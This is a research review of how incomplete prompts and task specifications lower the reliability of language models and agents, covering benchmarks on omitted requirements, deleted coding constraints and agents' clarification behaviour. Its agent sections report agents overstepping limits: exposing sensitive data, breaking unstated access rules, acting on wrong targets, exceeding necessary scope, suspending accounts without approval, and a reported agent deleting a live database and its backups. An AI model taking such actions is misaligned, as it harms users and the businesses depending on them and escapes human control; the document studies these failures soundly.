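Medical researchers know well that a strong association may not make a useful classifier. In the example, the odds of success are 75 to 25 with a complete specification and 45 to 55 without one, an odds ratio of about 3.7. *Interpretation of Genetic Association Studies* considers a yes-or-no genetic marker that detects 80% of the people with a disease. Even with an odds ratio of 10, the marker would wrongly flag about 29% of the people without the disease, and its AUC would be 0.76.

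Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If the team forecasts a 75% chance of success for complete specifications and 45% for incomplete ones, its forecasts are perfectly calibrated. A forecast of 60% for every task would also be perfectly calibrated, but its AUC would be only 0.5, because it doesn't rank any task above another.

The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 for a success, 0 for a failure), so lower is better.

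| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 75% if complete, 45% if incomplete | 0.2175 |
| 60% for every task | 0.24 |
| 100% if complete, 0% if incomplete | 0.35 |

Knowing which specifications are complete improves the forecasts slightly. But a forecaster who is certain that complete specifications produce right output and incomplete ones produce wrong output does worse than one who ignores the specification and always predicts the average success rate.

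A quarter of the complete specifications in the example still lead to a wrong output, and that figure cannot be read from the AUC. If completeness separated successes from failures exactly as well as before, the AUC would stay at 0.66, but about 5% of the complete specifications would fail if 90% of all outputs were right, and about 67% would fail if only 20% were right. Whether a given failure rate is tolerable depends on how serious an error would be, and Sosa and Betancourt point out that even calibrated probabilities do not settle what to do until someone has specified that.

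A prompt's completeness is also the same on every run. If a complete prompt succeeds in 75 runs out of 100, its completeness cannot show which 25 outputs are wrong. Identifying them takes information from the run itself, such as a test result or the agent's own confidence. Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent for its confidence only after it had finished.

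## What happens when a requirement is left out of a prompt

The most direct way to measure the effect of a missing requirement is to delete it from a prompt and still score the outputs against it. Because the task, model and scoring stay the same, this removes the confounding found in records of real projects, such as Sayagh's. Estimates from these experiments range from almost no effect to the loss of more than half of the correct answers.

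### Requirements that models meet without being told

Yang and colleagues measured the effect of omitting each requirement on three tasks, which were travel advice, product descriptions and explanations of computer code. Each task had 20 requirements and 100 test inputs. The researchers arranged the requirements in a circle and wrote 20 prompts per task, each stating ten neighbouring requirements and omitting the rest, so every requirement appeared in ten prompts. Short programs and LLM judges checked every output against all 20 requirements. A person who reviewed 1,095 of the judges' verdicts agreed with 95.6% of them.

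Yang and colleagues published the study in July 2026, but its main comparison used GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, which date from 2024 and early 2025.

Accuracy on a requirement was 22.6 percentage points lower on average when the prompt omitted it, and the largest drop was 93.1 points. Yet for 41.1% of the combinations of requirement, model and prompt, at least 98% of outputs met the requirement even though the prompt did not mention it.

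| Kind of requirement | Cases in which the model met it anyway |
|---|---|
| Format | 70.7% |
| Taken from developers' existing prompts | 65.2% |
| Applies to every input | 53.2% |
| Content | 39.9% |
| Style | 32.0% |
| Applies only to some inputs | 22.9% |
| Found by analysing faulty outputs | 21.5% |
| All requirements | 41.1% |

Post-training has probably already taught models habits that suit many tasks, such as opening with a summary. A warning about the weather matters only on some trips, so it is harder to anticipate. The high figure for developers' own requirements suggests that people often ask for things a model does by default. However, the format figure is based on only five requirements, and the figure for requirements drawn from faulty outputs is low partly because the researchers found those requirements by looking for what models got wrong.

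The scoring also inflates results for conditional requirements, because an output passes automatically when the requirement does not apply. Suppose 30 trips in 100 cross a border and the model never mentions visas. It still scores 70%, so stating the requirement can add at most 30 points, even though every traveller who needed the reminder went without it. The average fall of 22.6 points therefore probably understates the effect on those travellers.

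Some omitted requirements were still implied by other requirements in the prompt. The product task includes a minimum of 500 characters and, as a separate requirement, preferably at least 1,000. If a prompt omits the first but includes the second, the model still has an instruction to write more than 500 characters.

The researchers repeated the experiment on health advice and lesson planning. Accuracy was 83.6% for stated requirements and 59.5% for unstated ones, a gap similar to that in the first experiment. But the share of cases in which models met an unstated requirement almost every time was lower than in the first experiment, at 25.1%, so it depends heavily on the task and on who listed the requirements. The pattern also held for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer reasoning model.

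All these rates are for single requirements. If an output had to meet ten unstated requirements, and each was met 59.5% of the time, independently of the others, about one output in 180 would meet all ten.

### Changes to the prompt or the model

A model that meets an unstated requirement may stop meeting it when a developer edits an unrelated part of the prompt. Across Yang and colleagues' prompts, accuracy on an unstated requirement had a standard deviation of 8.9 points, more than twice the figure for stated ones. Some of the variation in stated requirements came from conflicts between them. With conflicting requirements excluded, the figure was 0.8 points for stated requirements and still between 7 and 8 for unstated ones. Safety advice for people travelling alone, for example, conflicted with no other requirement, but when the prompt didn't ask for it, how often the model gave it varied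 widely depending on which other requirements the prompt included.

Model updates had a similar effect. The researchers compared three versions of GPT-4o and three releases of Llama 3 70B on the same prompts. Most updates left accuracy on a requirement about the same or improved it. But accuracy fell by more than 20 points on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, product descriptions became 48% less likely to be easy to skim and 14% less likely to mention customer support. A developer who had never written those requirements down would probably not have tested for them either. Stating every requirement only partly solves the problem, because accuracy on stated requirements falls as the list grows.

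### Deleting one constraint from a programming problem

*When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller effect. The study tested ten models, from small open ones to GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, on two programming benchmarks. HumanEval has 164 short Python problems, each described in about 230 characters. The study also used 1,055 problems from LiveCodeBench, which come from programming contests. A contest problem typically includes a long description, limits on the input, a required format and several sample inputs with their outputs.

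GPT-5 mini deleted one constraint from each problem. According to an LLM judge, 89% of the deletions in HumanEval and 85% in LiveCodeBench removed exactly one requirement and changed nothing else. Each model then wrote one program per prompt at a temperature of zero, and a program counted as correct if it passed the benchmark's original tests.

Accuracy fell by 11.8 points on HumanEval and by only 0.9 on LiveCodeBench. The second figure conceals many changes in both directions.

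| Average per model | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 164 | 1,055 |
| Solved with the original prompt | 120 | 258 |
| Correct solutions broken by the deletion | 24.0 | 38.7 |
| Wrong solutions repaired by the deletion | 4.7 | 29.4 |
| Change in accuracy, in points | −11.8 | −0.9 |

On LiveCodeBench, the net loss was 38.7 − 29.4 = 9.3 problems out of 1,055.

Akli and colleagues attribute the difference between the benchmarks to redundancy. One LiveCodeBench problem asks for the smallest possible sum of n distinct positive integers, no two of which add up to k. The altered version omits "distinct positive", but a careful reader can recover both words from the first sample, which gives the answer for n = 5 and k = 4 as 18 (1 + 2 + 4 + 5 + 6). If the problem allowed repeats, five ones would give a total of 5, and if it allowed negative numbers, there would be no smallest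 sum.

Many constraints in programming contests are limits on the input, such as the largest number a program will receive. These limits can help a programmer choose a method, but a program that is correct and fast enough for any input doesn't depend on them.

### The road-network case

Akli and colleagues' main example of a repair involves such a limit. Roads of various lengths connect N cities, with exactly one route between any two, and the program must find the shortest trip that visits every city. A traveller who returns to the starting point has to use every road twice. A traveller who can stop anywhere saves the journey back, and saves the most by starting and finishing at the two cities that are farthest apart. The answer is therefore

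2 × (total length of the roads) − (length of the longest route)

In the sample, the roads total 9 and the longest route is 7, so the answer is 18 − 7 = 11.

With the full prompt, the model's program subtracted the length of the longest single road, 4, and printed 14. Without the line limiting each road's length to 10⁹, the model wrote a program that finds the city farthest from an arbitrary start, then the city farthest from that one. The distance between those two cities is the length of the longest route, and this program passed.

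The researchers say that the limit, together with a warning about very large numbers in the sample, steered the model towards a shortcut. They say this shortcut works only for star-shaped networks, but it fails there too. For example, roads of 2, 3 and 4 from a central city match the sample's figures, and the longest route is 3 + 4 = 7. Deleting the limit left the specification as complete as before, because the same answers are correct with or without it and Python can handle integers of any size. The case therefore shows that an extra line can accompany a worse output, but not that a less complete specification worked better.

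The researchers examined all 54 of Claude Sonnet 4's repairs in this way. They traced 21 to constraint lines that led the model to misread the input format, and 19 to constraints that suggested the wrong algorithm. Only four showed no causal link.

### Chance, floor effects and memorised problems

Those explanations come from comparing pairs of programs after the results were known, and many of the repairs may be due to chance. Almost any edit to a prompt changes some outputs. Akli and colleagues also tested versions of the problems that had typing and formatting errors but kept every requirement. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points on HumanEval and 0.4 on LiveCodeBench. On LiveCodeBench, these errors broke about 34 solutions per model and repaired about 30, based on subtracting the other alterations from the paper's totals. Deleting a constraint had a similar effect, breaking 39 and repairing 29.

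The researchers give more weight to repairs that occurred in several models. After a deletion, 27 of the 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems had repairs in at least two of the ten models. If each model's repairs had been spread randomly across the problems, about 31 problems would have had repairs in two or more models. Some constraints may well mislead models, but these figures don't distinguish that effect from ordinary instability.

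The contrast between the two benchmarks partly reflects a floor effect. StarCoder2 15B solved only 6.8% of the LiveCodeBench problems with the original prompts, so its accuracy could not fall by more than 6.8 points. Deletions broke 20% of the previously correct solutions on HumanEval and 15% on LiveCodeBench, a much narrower gap than 11.8 against 0.9 points. LiveCodeBench also had about 800 failures per model that a change could fix by chance, while HumanEval had about 44.

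Memorisation may also have affected the results. Earlier research found that 8% to 18% of HumanEval overlaps with training data. A model that remembers a solution may not need the deleted constraint, so Akli and colleagues regard the falls they measured as a lower bound. But changing the text could also lower scores by disrupting recall. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B lost 3.1 points on HumanEval when the researchers reworded the descriptions, and another 9.1 when they renamed the functions as well. They kept the function names when they deleted constraints, and the small effect of typing errors suggests that most solutions did not depend on the exact text. Disrupted recall is therefore unlikely to explain most of the 11.8-point fall.

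Richter and Papadakis provide a better test of all three explanations. They tested newer models on underspecified versions of both benchmarks, drawing up to 25 programs per problem instead of one. They limited LiveCodeBench to 182 problems published after the models' training data ended. They also included MBPP+, a set of simple Python tasks from which an earlier study had removed one or more requirements.

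| Accuracy before and after | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4.1 mini | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 79.7% → 39.1% | 75.8% → 32.7% | 76.5% → 32.7% |
| HumanEval+ | 92.9% → 87.9% | 84.1% → 71.4% | 68.0% → 61.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | 30.8% → 28.5% | 28.1% → 25.2% | 37.0% → 34.4% |

The models lost 51% to 57% of their correct answers on MBPP+, 5% to 15% on HumanEval+ and 7% to 10% on LiveCodeBench. These relative losses are quite similar for HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench, the two benchmarks that Akli and colleagues contrasted, and much larger for MBPP+. Richter and Papadakis point out that HumanEval and LiveCodeBench problems include sample inputs and outputs, which partly make up for missing text. That supports the redundancy explanation, but it suggests that a few samples matter more than a long description. The comparison is imperfect because the MBPP+ versions came from a different study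 and may have lost more information.

On MBPP+, the models rarely produced the intended program by luck. Even when one success in 25 attempts counted as solving a problem, accuracy remained 38 to 43 points lower than with the original descriptions.

### Comparing vague prompts with detailed ones

Kim (2025) varied the overall level of detail in *DETAIL Matters*, having GPT-4 write 30 reasoning tasks and then two vaguer versions of each. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 60% on the vaguest versions to 83% on the most detailed, and o3-mini's rose from 34% to 68%. The gain was 47 points for mathematics, 36 for logic puzzles and 29 for questions about code, but only 8 for common sense and 2 for decisions. Each type had only six tasks, so a single task could move an average by up to 17 points.

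GPT-3.5 scored the outputs on whether each one meant the same as a stored answer, and nobody checked its verdicts or the tasks. The rewriting is a more serious problem, because Kim instructed GPT-4 to remove constraints as well as guidance. Guidance helps with the method, whereas a constraint can determine which answer is right. If a mathematics problem loses one of its numbers, the stored answer may no longer be correct for the question the model received. Part of the gain may therefore come from making the question match the stored answer again.

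*Less Back-and-Forth* (Ghosh, 2026) compared short prompts with versions that added a role or rules, the context and an answer format. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok each handled two examples of each of four kinds of task. The short prompts averaged 5.67 out of 8, and the expanded ones averaged 7.50. The expanded prompt scored higher in 20 of the 24 matched pairs, lower in three and the same in one. Prompts that told the model to ask questions first averaged 6.67.

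The people who ran the prompts also scored the answers for completion, correctness, compliance and clarity. They knew which prompt had produced each answer, and no second rater checked the scores. The largest gain was in coding, from 4.67 to 7.83. One short coding prompt was "Generate code for user input", while its expanded version asked for a program that checks whether a word or phrase reads the same backwards. These are different tasks, and only the second has a clear standard of success. Both studies suggest that detail usually helps, but neither gives a dependable estimate of how much.

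### Results on newer models

More capable models are better at meeting requirements that the prompt leaves out, at least when those requirements are conventional. In Yang and colleagues' study, there were 44.7% of cases in which o3-mini met an unstated requirement almost every time, about a fifth more than for Llama 3.3. But tests on models from 2026 still show large losses when requirements are left out.

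*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) tests whether a model gives the right kind of response to a request and includes what that kind of response requires, such as a sufficiently specific question. With the original prompts, 50.79% of GPT-6 Astra's responses passed. When the prompts also stated the required content, 94.40% passed the same core checks. Claude and Gemini models showed the same pattern. Many of the original failures were the right kind of response but lacked required content that the model could not reliably infer from the prompt.

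*IdeaAMBIG* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 50 real descriptions of research ideas that omitted a detail needed to turn them into code. The model received the descriptions with and without a note that identified the gap and supplied the detail. The share of implementations that passed all the tests was 45% without the note and 85% with it. Some code passed without using the intended method, so these results may understate the effect of the gaps.

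In the extreme case, a model has no basis for guessing what was left out. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test in which an agent needed five specific facts for work that was otherwise trivial. The number of correct results exactly matched the number of facts in the description, whether that was none, one, three or five. The length of the description made little difference.

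Tests on agents also show that the effect depends on what type of information is missing. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, found that research agents did worse when a question omitted its scope or technical terms than when it omitted the user's preferences. Huang and colleagues found that missing constraints mainly reduced compliance rather than completion.

These results give a rough idea of pᵢ, the chance that a system guesses an unstated requirement correctly. It is close to 1 for a common formatting convention and close to 0 for an arbitrary fact that appears nowhere else. A sample answer in the prompt can raise it for a rule that has been deleted. Better training can improve a model's guesses about what people usually want, but it cannot supply a fact that only one user knows. How much an omission reduces reliability therefore depends on whether the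 model's default behavior or the rest of the prompt would fill the gap, and this can change if an update alters that behavior.

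## What agents do when instructions are incomplete

A model that answers once has to guess whatever its prompt leaves out. An agent can also search files and databases for the missing information, or stop and ask the user. But if it acts on a wrong guess, the user may find out only after it has deleted a file or opened a confidential record. Several benchmarks remove information from agents' tasks and record what the agents do.

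### The same tasks in seven versions

Huang and colleagues adapted AM-Bench's 48 tasks from two existing benchmarks. The tasks include sales reports, meeting schedules, directory permissions and software repairs. Each has a full version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. The researchers ran five models in each of four harnesses, three times per version, which makes 20,160 runs. Each run had a five-minute limit, and nobody replied if the agent asked a question.

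The scoring stayed the same across all seven versions. An agent completed a task if it produced the required output through the required steps, complied if it broke none of the full version's constraints, and succeeded if it did both.

| Version | Completion | Compliance | Success | Success in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 10.8% |
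| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 3.4% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 14.2% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 7.2% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 23.5% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Agents mostly left work unfinished when the goal or the context had gaps. When the goal was missing, 80.0% of runs broke no rule but did not complete the task. Some of those agents stopped to ask, which is a reasonable response to a request with no goal, but they could not finish without a reply.

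Gaps in the constraints hardly affected how many tasks agents completed. With the constraints missing, agents completed slightly more tasks than with full information, but they broke a rule in every task they completed. The finished work can look the same whether or not an agent broke a rule. In one task, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote twelve identical reports on a website's access logs, six with full constraints and six with ambiguous ones. It broke an access rule in five of those runs.

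Incomplete instructions also made agents less consistent. When the goal was ambiguous, average success fell to about a third of its level with full information, while the share of tasks that succeeded in all three runs fell to about a sixth of its own. Gaps in the context increased token use the most, from about 107,000 per run to 181,000 when the context was ambiguous and 166,000 when it was missing. The agents probably used much of that to find and compare possible data sources, but most of these runs still failed.

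A system's score on complete specifications poorly predicted its score on incomplete ones. GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash both succeeded in about 82% of runs with full information, but averaged 13.6% and 24.8%, respectively, across the six incomplete versions. The effect of the harness varied by model. Switching from the OpenClaw harness to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average on incomplete tasks by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1.

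### Whether the zero was built in

Huang and colleagues had good reason to keep the hidden constraints in the scoring, because a user would object to an agent opening a confidential file even if the user had forgotten to forbid it. But an agent can comply with a hidden constraint only by luck, by habit or by picking up on some other cue, and the benchmark removed most of the cues.

In the scheduling task, the full request bans access to protected profiles and validation packets, and the validation tool's description warns that the tool exposes protected credentials and is not needed. The version with missing constraints drops the ban and the warning, and the tool now offers the complete validation packet for the task. The request also tells the agent to use any readiness or validation material that appears useful. An agent that does so breaks the hidden ban. The instructions for building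 the variants allowed such invitations, so other tasks may contain them too.

Agents could finish the work without the restricted material, so the scoring alone did not make success impossible. Huang and colleagues ran GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness on 33 tasks where the restricted tools were available in every version. The agent exposed sensitive data in none of 99 runs with full information, 56 of 99 with ambiguous constraints and 98 of 99 with missing ones. The 0.0% is therefore best read as the result of removing a ban and making the forbidden action look helpful. It doesn't show how often agents break an unstated rule that a sensible person would guess.

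The ambiguous version is somewhat more informative because it still bans clearly secret material. Across all tasks, agents broke a constraint in 53.4% of these runs. Even here, an agent could not always tell from a tool's description what the tool would return.

A missing constraint can also lead to a more careful response. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) examines cases in which the harness condenses a long history into a summary that keeps the objective but drops a prohibition. In a moderation task, two models received the same defective summary and drafted the same recommendation to suspend five accounts. One, hy4-preview, asked the policy lead for approval, while the other, deepseek-v4-flash, suspended the accounts. This is only one pair of runs, but the obvious seriousness of suspending accounts may have made a request for approval more likely than in AM-Bench's scheduling task. The example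 also shows that a user's complete specification can become incomplete before the agent acts.

### When the instruction does not identify the target

Many serious accidents in computer operations involve the right kind of action on the wrong object. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 case in which an agent was reportedly working on a test environment for the company PocketOS. It deleted the company's live database and its backups, disrupting the car-rental businesses that relied on them.

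To study such errors, they built UnderSpecBench from 69 operations tasks, such as deleting old code branches, restarting a service or silencing an alert. Each task draws on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool. The researchers varied three features of the instruction:

- how clearly it stated the intended action (four levels)
- how precisely it identified the target (four levels)
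- whether it placed the action on a contained system or on a shared or live one, where damage would spread further (two levels)

That gives 32 prompts per task and 2,208 in total. The environment and the correct action stayed the same, so differences in the results come from the wording.

Five combinations of model and harness ran the tasks without human approval. A program compared the system's state before and after each run. A run counted as a safe success if the agent performed the intended action on the right object and did nothing broader than necessary. Stopping or asking a question counted as neither a success nor a violation.

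| Result when the agent acted | Uniquely named target | Vaguest target |
|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| Acted on a wrong target | 9.6% | 75.1% |
| Exceeded the necessary scope | 31.4% | 87.0% |

The last two rows overlap because one action can count in both. The vaguest wording, such as "the old one", fitted several objects, so picking one would often be wrong. Agents still acted in about 60% of those runs, compared with 71% when the instruction named a unique target. Counting every run, safe success fell from about 48% with a unique target to 5% with the vaguest wording.

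Vague wording about the intended action did less harm than failing to identify the object. Among runs that included an action, the rate of safe success fell from 50.9% at the clearest level to 29.4% at the vaguest. Agents could often work out what to do if they knew which object the user meant, but they had no good way to infer a missing object from the surroundings.

Agents behaved almost the same whether the prompt named a contained system or a shared or live one, where damage could spread further. They acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared or live ones, and refusals rose only from 0.5% to 1.0%. When they acted, they succeeded safely in 42.4% and 43.0% of runs, respectively. The similar success rates are unsurprising because the right action was the same in both cases, but a careful engineer would confirm an unclear instruction more often before changing a live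 system. An explicit instruction to ask first might work better than naming the system.

### Violations per run and per action

In the study, agents crossed at least one boundary in 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which they acted, and in 27.0–46.3% of all runs. The abstract gives the higher range as a share of runs, but the introduction specifies that it covers only those in which the agent acted.

How the systems compare depends on whether violation rates cover all runs or only those in which the system acted. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code and DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode each committed a violation in about 56% of the runs in which they acted. But Haiku acted in only 48% of its runs and DeepSeek in 83%, so Haiku's violation rate over all runs was 27.0% and DeepSeek's was 46.3%. DeepSeek also had more safe successes, 36.8% against 21.4%, so users might prefer it if completed work matters more to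 them than the damage they would have to repair.

How often the agent exceeded the necessary scope also depended on the type of system. It did so in 14.4% to 37.6% of runs on seven kinds of task that involve changing a single object. The rate was 59.8% for deployment and traffic control, and 77.2% for infrastructure and monitoring, where one setting can affect many services. A gap in the instruction is therefore more dangerous in these systems.

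Ji and colleagues note that each task allows only one correct action, and that people could disagree about the minimal scope in a few cases. They also tested smaller models such as Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, so the exact rates may not apply to the strongest current agents.

### How the choice of tasks sets the average drop

AM-Bench and UnderSpecBench remove information according to categories that the researchers chose in advance. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, instead use repeated trials to find out which omissions matter. A language model divides a task description into small pieces, such as a file name or a threshold, and then deletes one or two of the pieces it judges important and hard to guess. Agents attempt each shortened version several times, and the results determine its class:

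- critical, if every attempt fails
- divergent, if at least one attempt succeeds but the attempts end in different states
- benign, if every attempt reaches the same successful result

The researchers discarded any version that had become a different but valid task. If someone deletes the age range from "Find me all users between the age of 18-34", agents will sensibly return all users. Discarding these versions makes the critical class cleaner, but it leaves out a serious kind of gap. A person who wanted the age range would still reject the result, and the agent couldn't tell from the request that anything was missing.

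The final set has 285 task versions from three benchmarks, which cover tool use (MCP-Atlas), software repair (SWE-Bench Pro) and office work (TheAgentCompany). On MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 100% of the original tasks and 47% of the shortened ones.

The 100% follows from how the researchers selected the tasks. They kept only those that Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had each solved at least once in three attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which weren't used for the selection, solved 87% and 93% of the originals. Selecting solvable tasks makes sense, because removing information from a task an agent can't do reveals little. But it means the drop was measured on tasks well within the model's ability, and it may be larger than the drop on a typical mix of work.

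Pu and colleagues also fixed the share of each class in the MCP-Atlas set. The table gives Opus 4.5's results with and without a tool for asking the user questions.

| Class | Share of versions | Solved without questions | Solved with questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 50% | 14% | 70% |
| Divergent | 30% | 73% | 77% |
| Benign | 20% | 90% | 100% |
| Weighted average | 100% | 47% | 78% |

The average without questions is 0.5 × 14 + 0.3 × 73 + 0.2 × 90 ≈ 47. If the researchers had used 20% critical and 50% benign versions, the same results would have averaged about 70%, a drop of 30 points instead of 53. The 53-point drop therefore can't be used to estimate how much an ordinary omission lowers the average. The results within each class are more useful, although the labels are not exact, since Opus 4.5 still solved 14% of the versions labelled critical.

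All these figures are pass@3, so Opus 4.5's average success rate per attempt could be anywhere from about 16%, if it solved each of the 47 versions only once in three attempts, to 47%, if it solved them every time. Pu and colleagues do not report pass^3, the share solved in all three attempts. But the two measures can differ widely, as on AM-Bench, where agents given an ambiguous goal succeeded at least once in three runs on 39.7% of tasks and in all three runs on 10.8%.

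### Vague details and missing details

The two benchmarks' results appear to conflict on whether vague or missing information is worse. In AM-Bench, missing information reduced success more than ambiguous information did in all three categories. Pu and colleagues found the reverse when they tested Gemini 3 Flash on office tasks. Pass@3 was 29.6% when they deleted details and 19.2% when they replaced them with vague phrases.

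The likely explanation is that the vague versions contained different amounts of information. AM-Bench's ambiguous scheduling request, for example, keeps part of the ban. In the office tasks, a phrase such as "the file" gives almost no information about which file the user means. It can also make the request look complete, so the agent picks a plausible file and continues. A user who cannot supply a detail may therefore do better to say so than to use a general phrase.

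### Whether agents detect the gap

Agents in AM-Bench seldom asked for clarification, and they asked least when a constraint was missing. They asked in 31.8% of runs with a missing goal, 15.6% with missing context and 4.9% with missing constraints. An agent cannot proceed without a goal, but it can finish a task without learning that it needed permission. These rates may understate how often the models would ask with a person present, because at least one harness ran in a non-interactive mode.

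Ji and colleagues similarly found that agents asked questions more often as the target became vaguer, but not as the possible damage grew. When the intended action became vaguer, Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked questions in 30.2% of runs at the clearest level, 63.1% at the third and 49.6% at the vaguest. The researchers suggest that an unclear target gives the agent an obvious question, such as which of three branches to delete, while a very vague intention gives it nothing so definite to ask about.

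A more direct test is whether an agent asks questions when information is missing and stays quiet when it is not. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write a less detailed version of each of the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified. They gave agents either the original or the less detailed version and allowed them to ask questions. The instructions ranged from a neutral statement that asking was possible to a warning that it was critical to success.

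| Model and encouragement | Correct decisions | Asked about a full description | Did not ask about a shortened one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, neutral | 74% | 8% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, strong | 89% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, neutral | 60% | 0% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, moderate | 84% | 24% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, strong | 52% | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder, any | 50% | 0% | 100% |

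An agent that always asks for clarification, or never asks, makes the correct decision about half the time. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 Coder were close to those two extremes. Encouraging the Claude Sonnet models to ask helped them, but no single wording was best for every model. Strong encouragement reduced Claude Sonnet 3.5's accuracy to 76%, because the model asked more often about descriptions that were already complete.

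Shortening the descriptions often removed code samples and error messages, so these gaps should have been relatively easy to spot. The researchers counted only questions in the first three turns, and they tested models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may distinguish the cases better, but the low rates in AM-Bench, which used models from 2026, suggest that they still do not ask by default.

The harness can affect an agent's behavior as much as the model does. In UnderSpecBench, Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex, its maker's own harness, and in 10.5% of runs in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after producing a plan. Ji and colleagues suspect that a dedicated tool for asking the user explains the difference, but they did not test this. In AM-Bench, agents in NullClaw asked in 26.6% of incomplete runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses.

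What an agent is told about the user also affects how often it asks questions. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting to answer questions or that the user was busy and should rarely be disturbed. Over 300 attempts, it asked 266 questions in the first case and 124 in the second. Questions raised its score for partial progress by 25.6 points when the user was waiting and by 16.7 when the user was busy.

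Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They instead trained models with one reward for asking at the right time and another for asking questions whose answers make the correct result more likely.

### What the answers recover

When agents do ask for missing details, the answers can greatly improve their results. On MCP-Atlas, the question tool raised Opus 4.5's pass@3 from 47% to 78%, with most of the improvement coming from critical versions. A language model played the user, with access to the original task and the deleted details, and answered only questions about those details.

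The gains were uneven across benchmarks and models. On the software tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 used the tool in 81% of attempts and improved from 69% to 91%. Sonnet 4.5 used it in 11% of attempts and did not improve, though it started higher, at 79%. On the office tasks, Opus 4.5 improved from 31.8% to 38.9%, still well below the 61.5% it scored on the original tasks.

In a separate experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required agents to ask questions, so the agents didn't have to notice that information was missing. Claude Sonnet 4 then reached 89% of the success rate it had with full descriptions, while Llama 3.1 reached 54%. The reported improvements of up to 74% are relative, so a 74% improvement would raise a success rate of 20% to about 35%, not to 94%. The stronger agents often looked through the code first and then asked only for what they couldn't find there.

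Requiring questions before work starts recovers only part of the performance lost to incomplete instructions. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, removed up to three kinds of information, such as error messages or the expected behaviour, from descriptions of software problems. An agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7% across 700 shortened descriptions. In a second test, on 250 problems, another model asked questions before the agent started work.

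| Source of questions | Success | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| A small model trained to ask | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| None, with the full description | 41.6% | 0 |

By asking questions, GPT-5 recovered 13.2 of the 19.2 points it lost to missing information, or about 69%. Only about 37% of its questions had an answer in the full description. The trained model did about as well with fewer questions, solving just three more problems than GPT-5 out of 250. When the researchers trained the model without rewarding answerable questions, its success rate was 24.4%, hardly better than with no questions. Asking more questions did not reliably help, because later questions were less likely to have an answer.

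The evidence is less clear on which details an agent should ask for first. In the same study, error messages had the strongest association with success, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the ranking is only a rough guide. *RealSWE* (2026) instead recommends stating the desired behaviour when requesting a bug fix and the motivation when requesting a new feature. Neither study tested the strongest coding models.

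All these experiments used simulated users who had the full description, answered at once and never lost patience. *RealSWE* points out that real users may leave out the desired behaviour because they have not decided what it should be. A question may still prompt them to decide, but they may not have a ready answer.

### Why questions rarely prevent constraint violations

The agents in AM-Bench received no replies to their questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated how replies would have affected the results. For each run in which an agent asked a question, they replaced the result with the average result for the same task, model and harness with full information. They left all other runs unchanged.

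| Missing part | Observed success | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Answers to the agents' questions about a missing goal would have recovered a lot of unfinished work. When constraints were missing, answers would have raised compliance only from 4.7% to 9.4%. Those answers would have been valuable, because the runs that included a question had an average success rate of 64.8% with full information. But few agents asked, and their questions covered only 4.2% of the failures that full information would have prevented. Even this estimate may be too high, since it assumes a complete answer and ignores any rule the agent broke before asking.

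The seemingly more encouraging results from MCP-Atlas mostly concern details that an agent needs to produce the answer, so it has a reason to ask for them. Pu and colleagues removed constraints that were mostly thresholds, filters and methods, such as how many customers to list or which period to cover. The question tool then raised Opus 4.5's pass@3 from 36.7% to 77.5%. An agent has less reason to ask about a ban on opening a file, because it can finish without knowing about it.

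Huang and colleagues therefore advise users to state first which data an agent may access and which actions it may take. Ji and colleagues also recommend controls outside the agent, such as software that blocks destructive commands or requires a person to confirm them. These controls can work even if the agent never detects that a constraint is missing.

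## What examples add to a stated task

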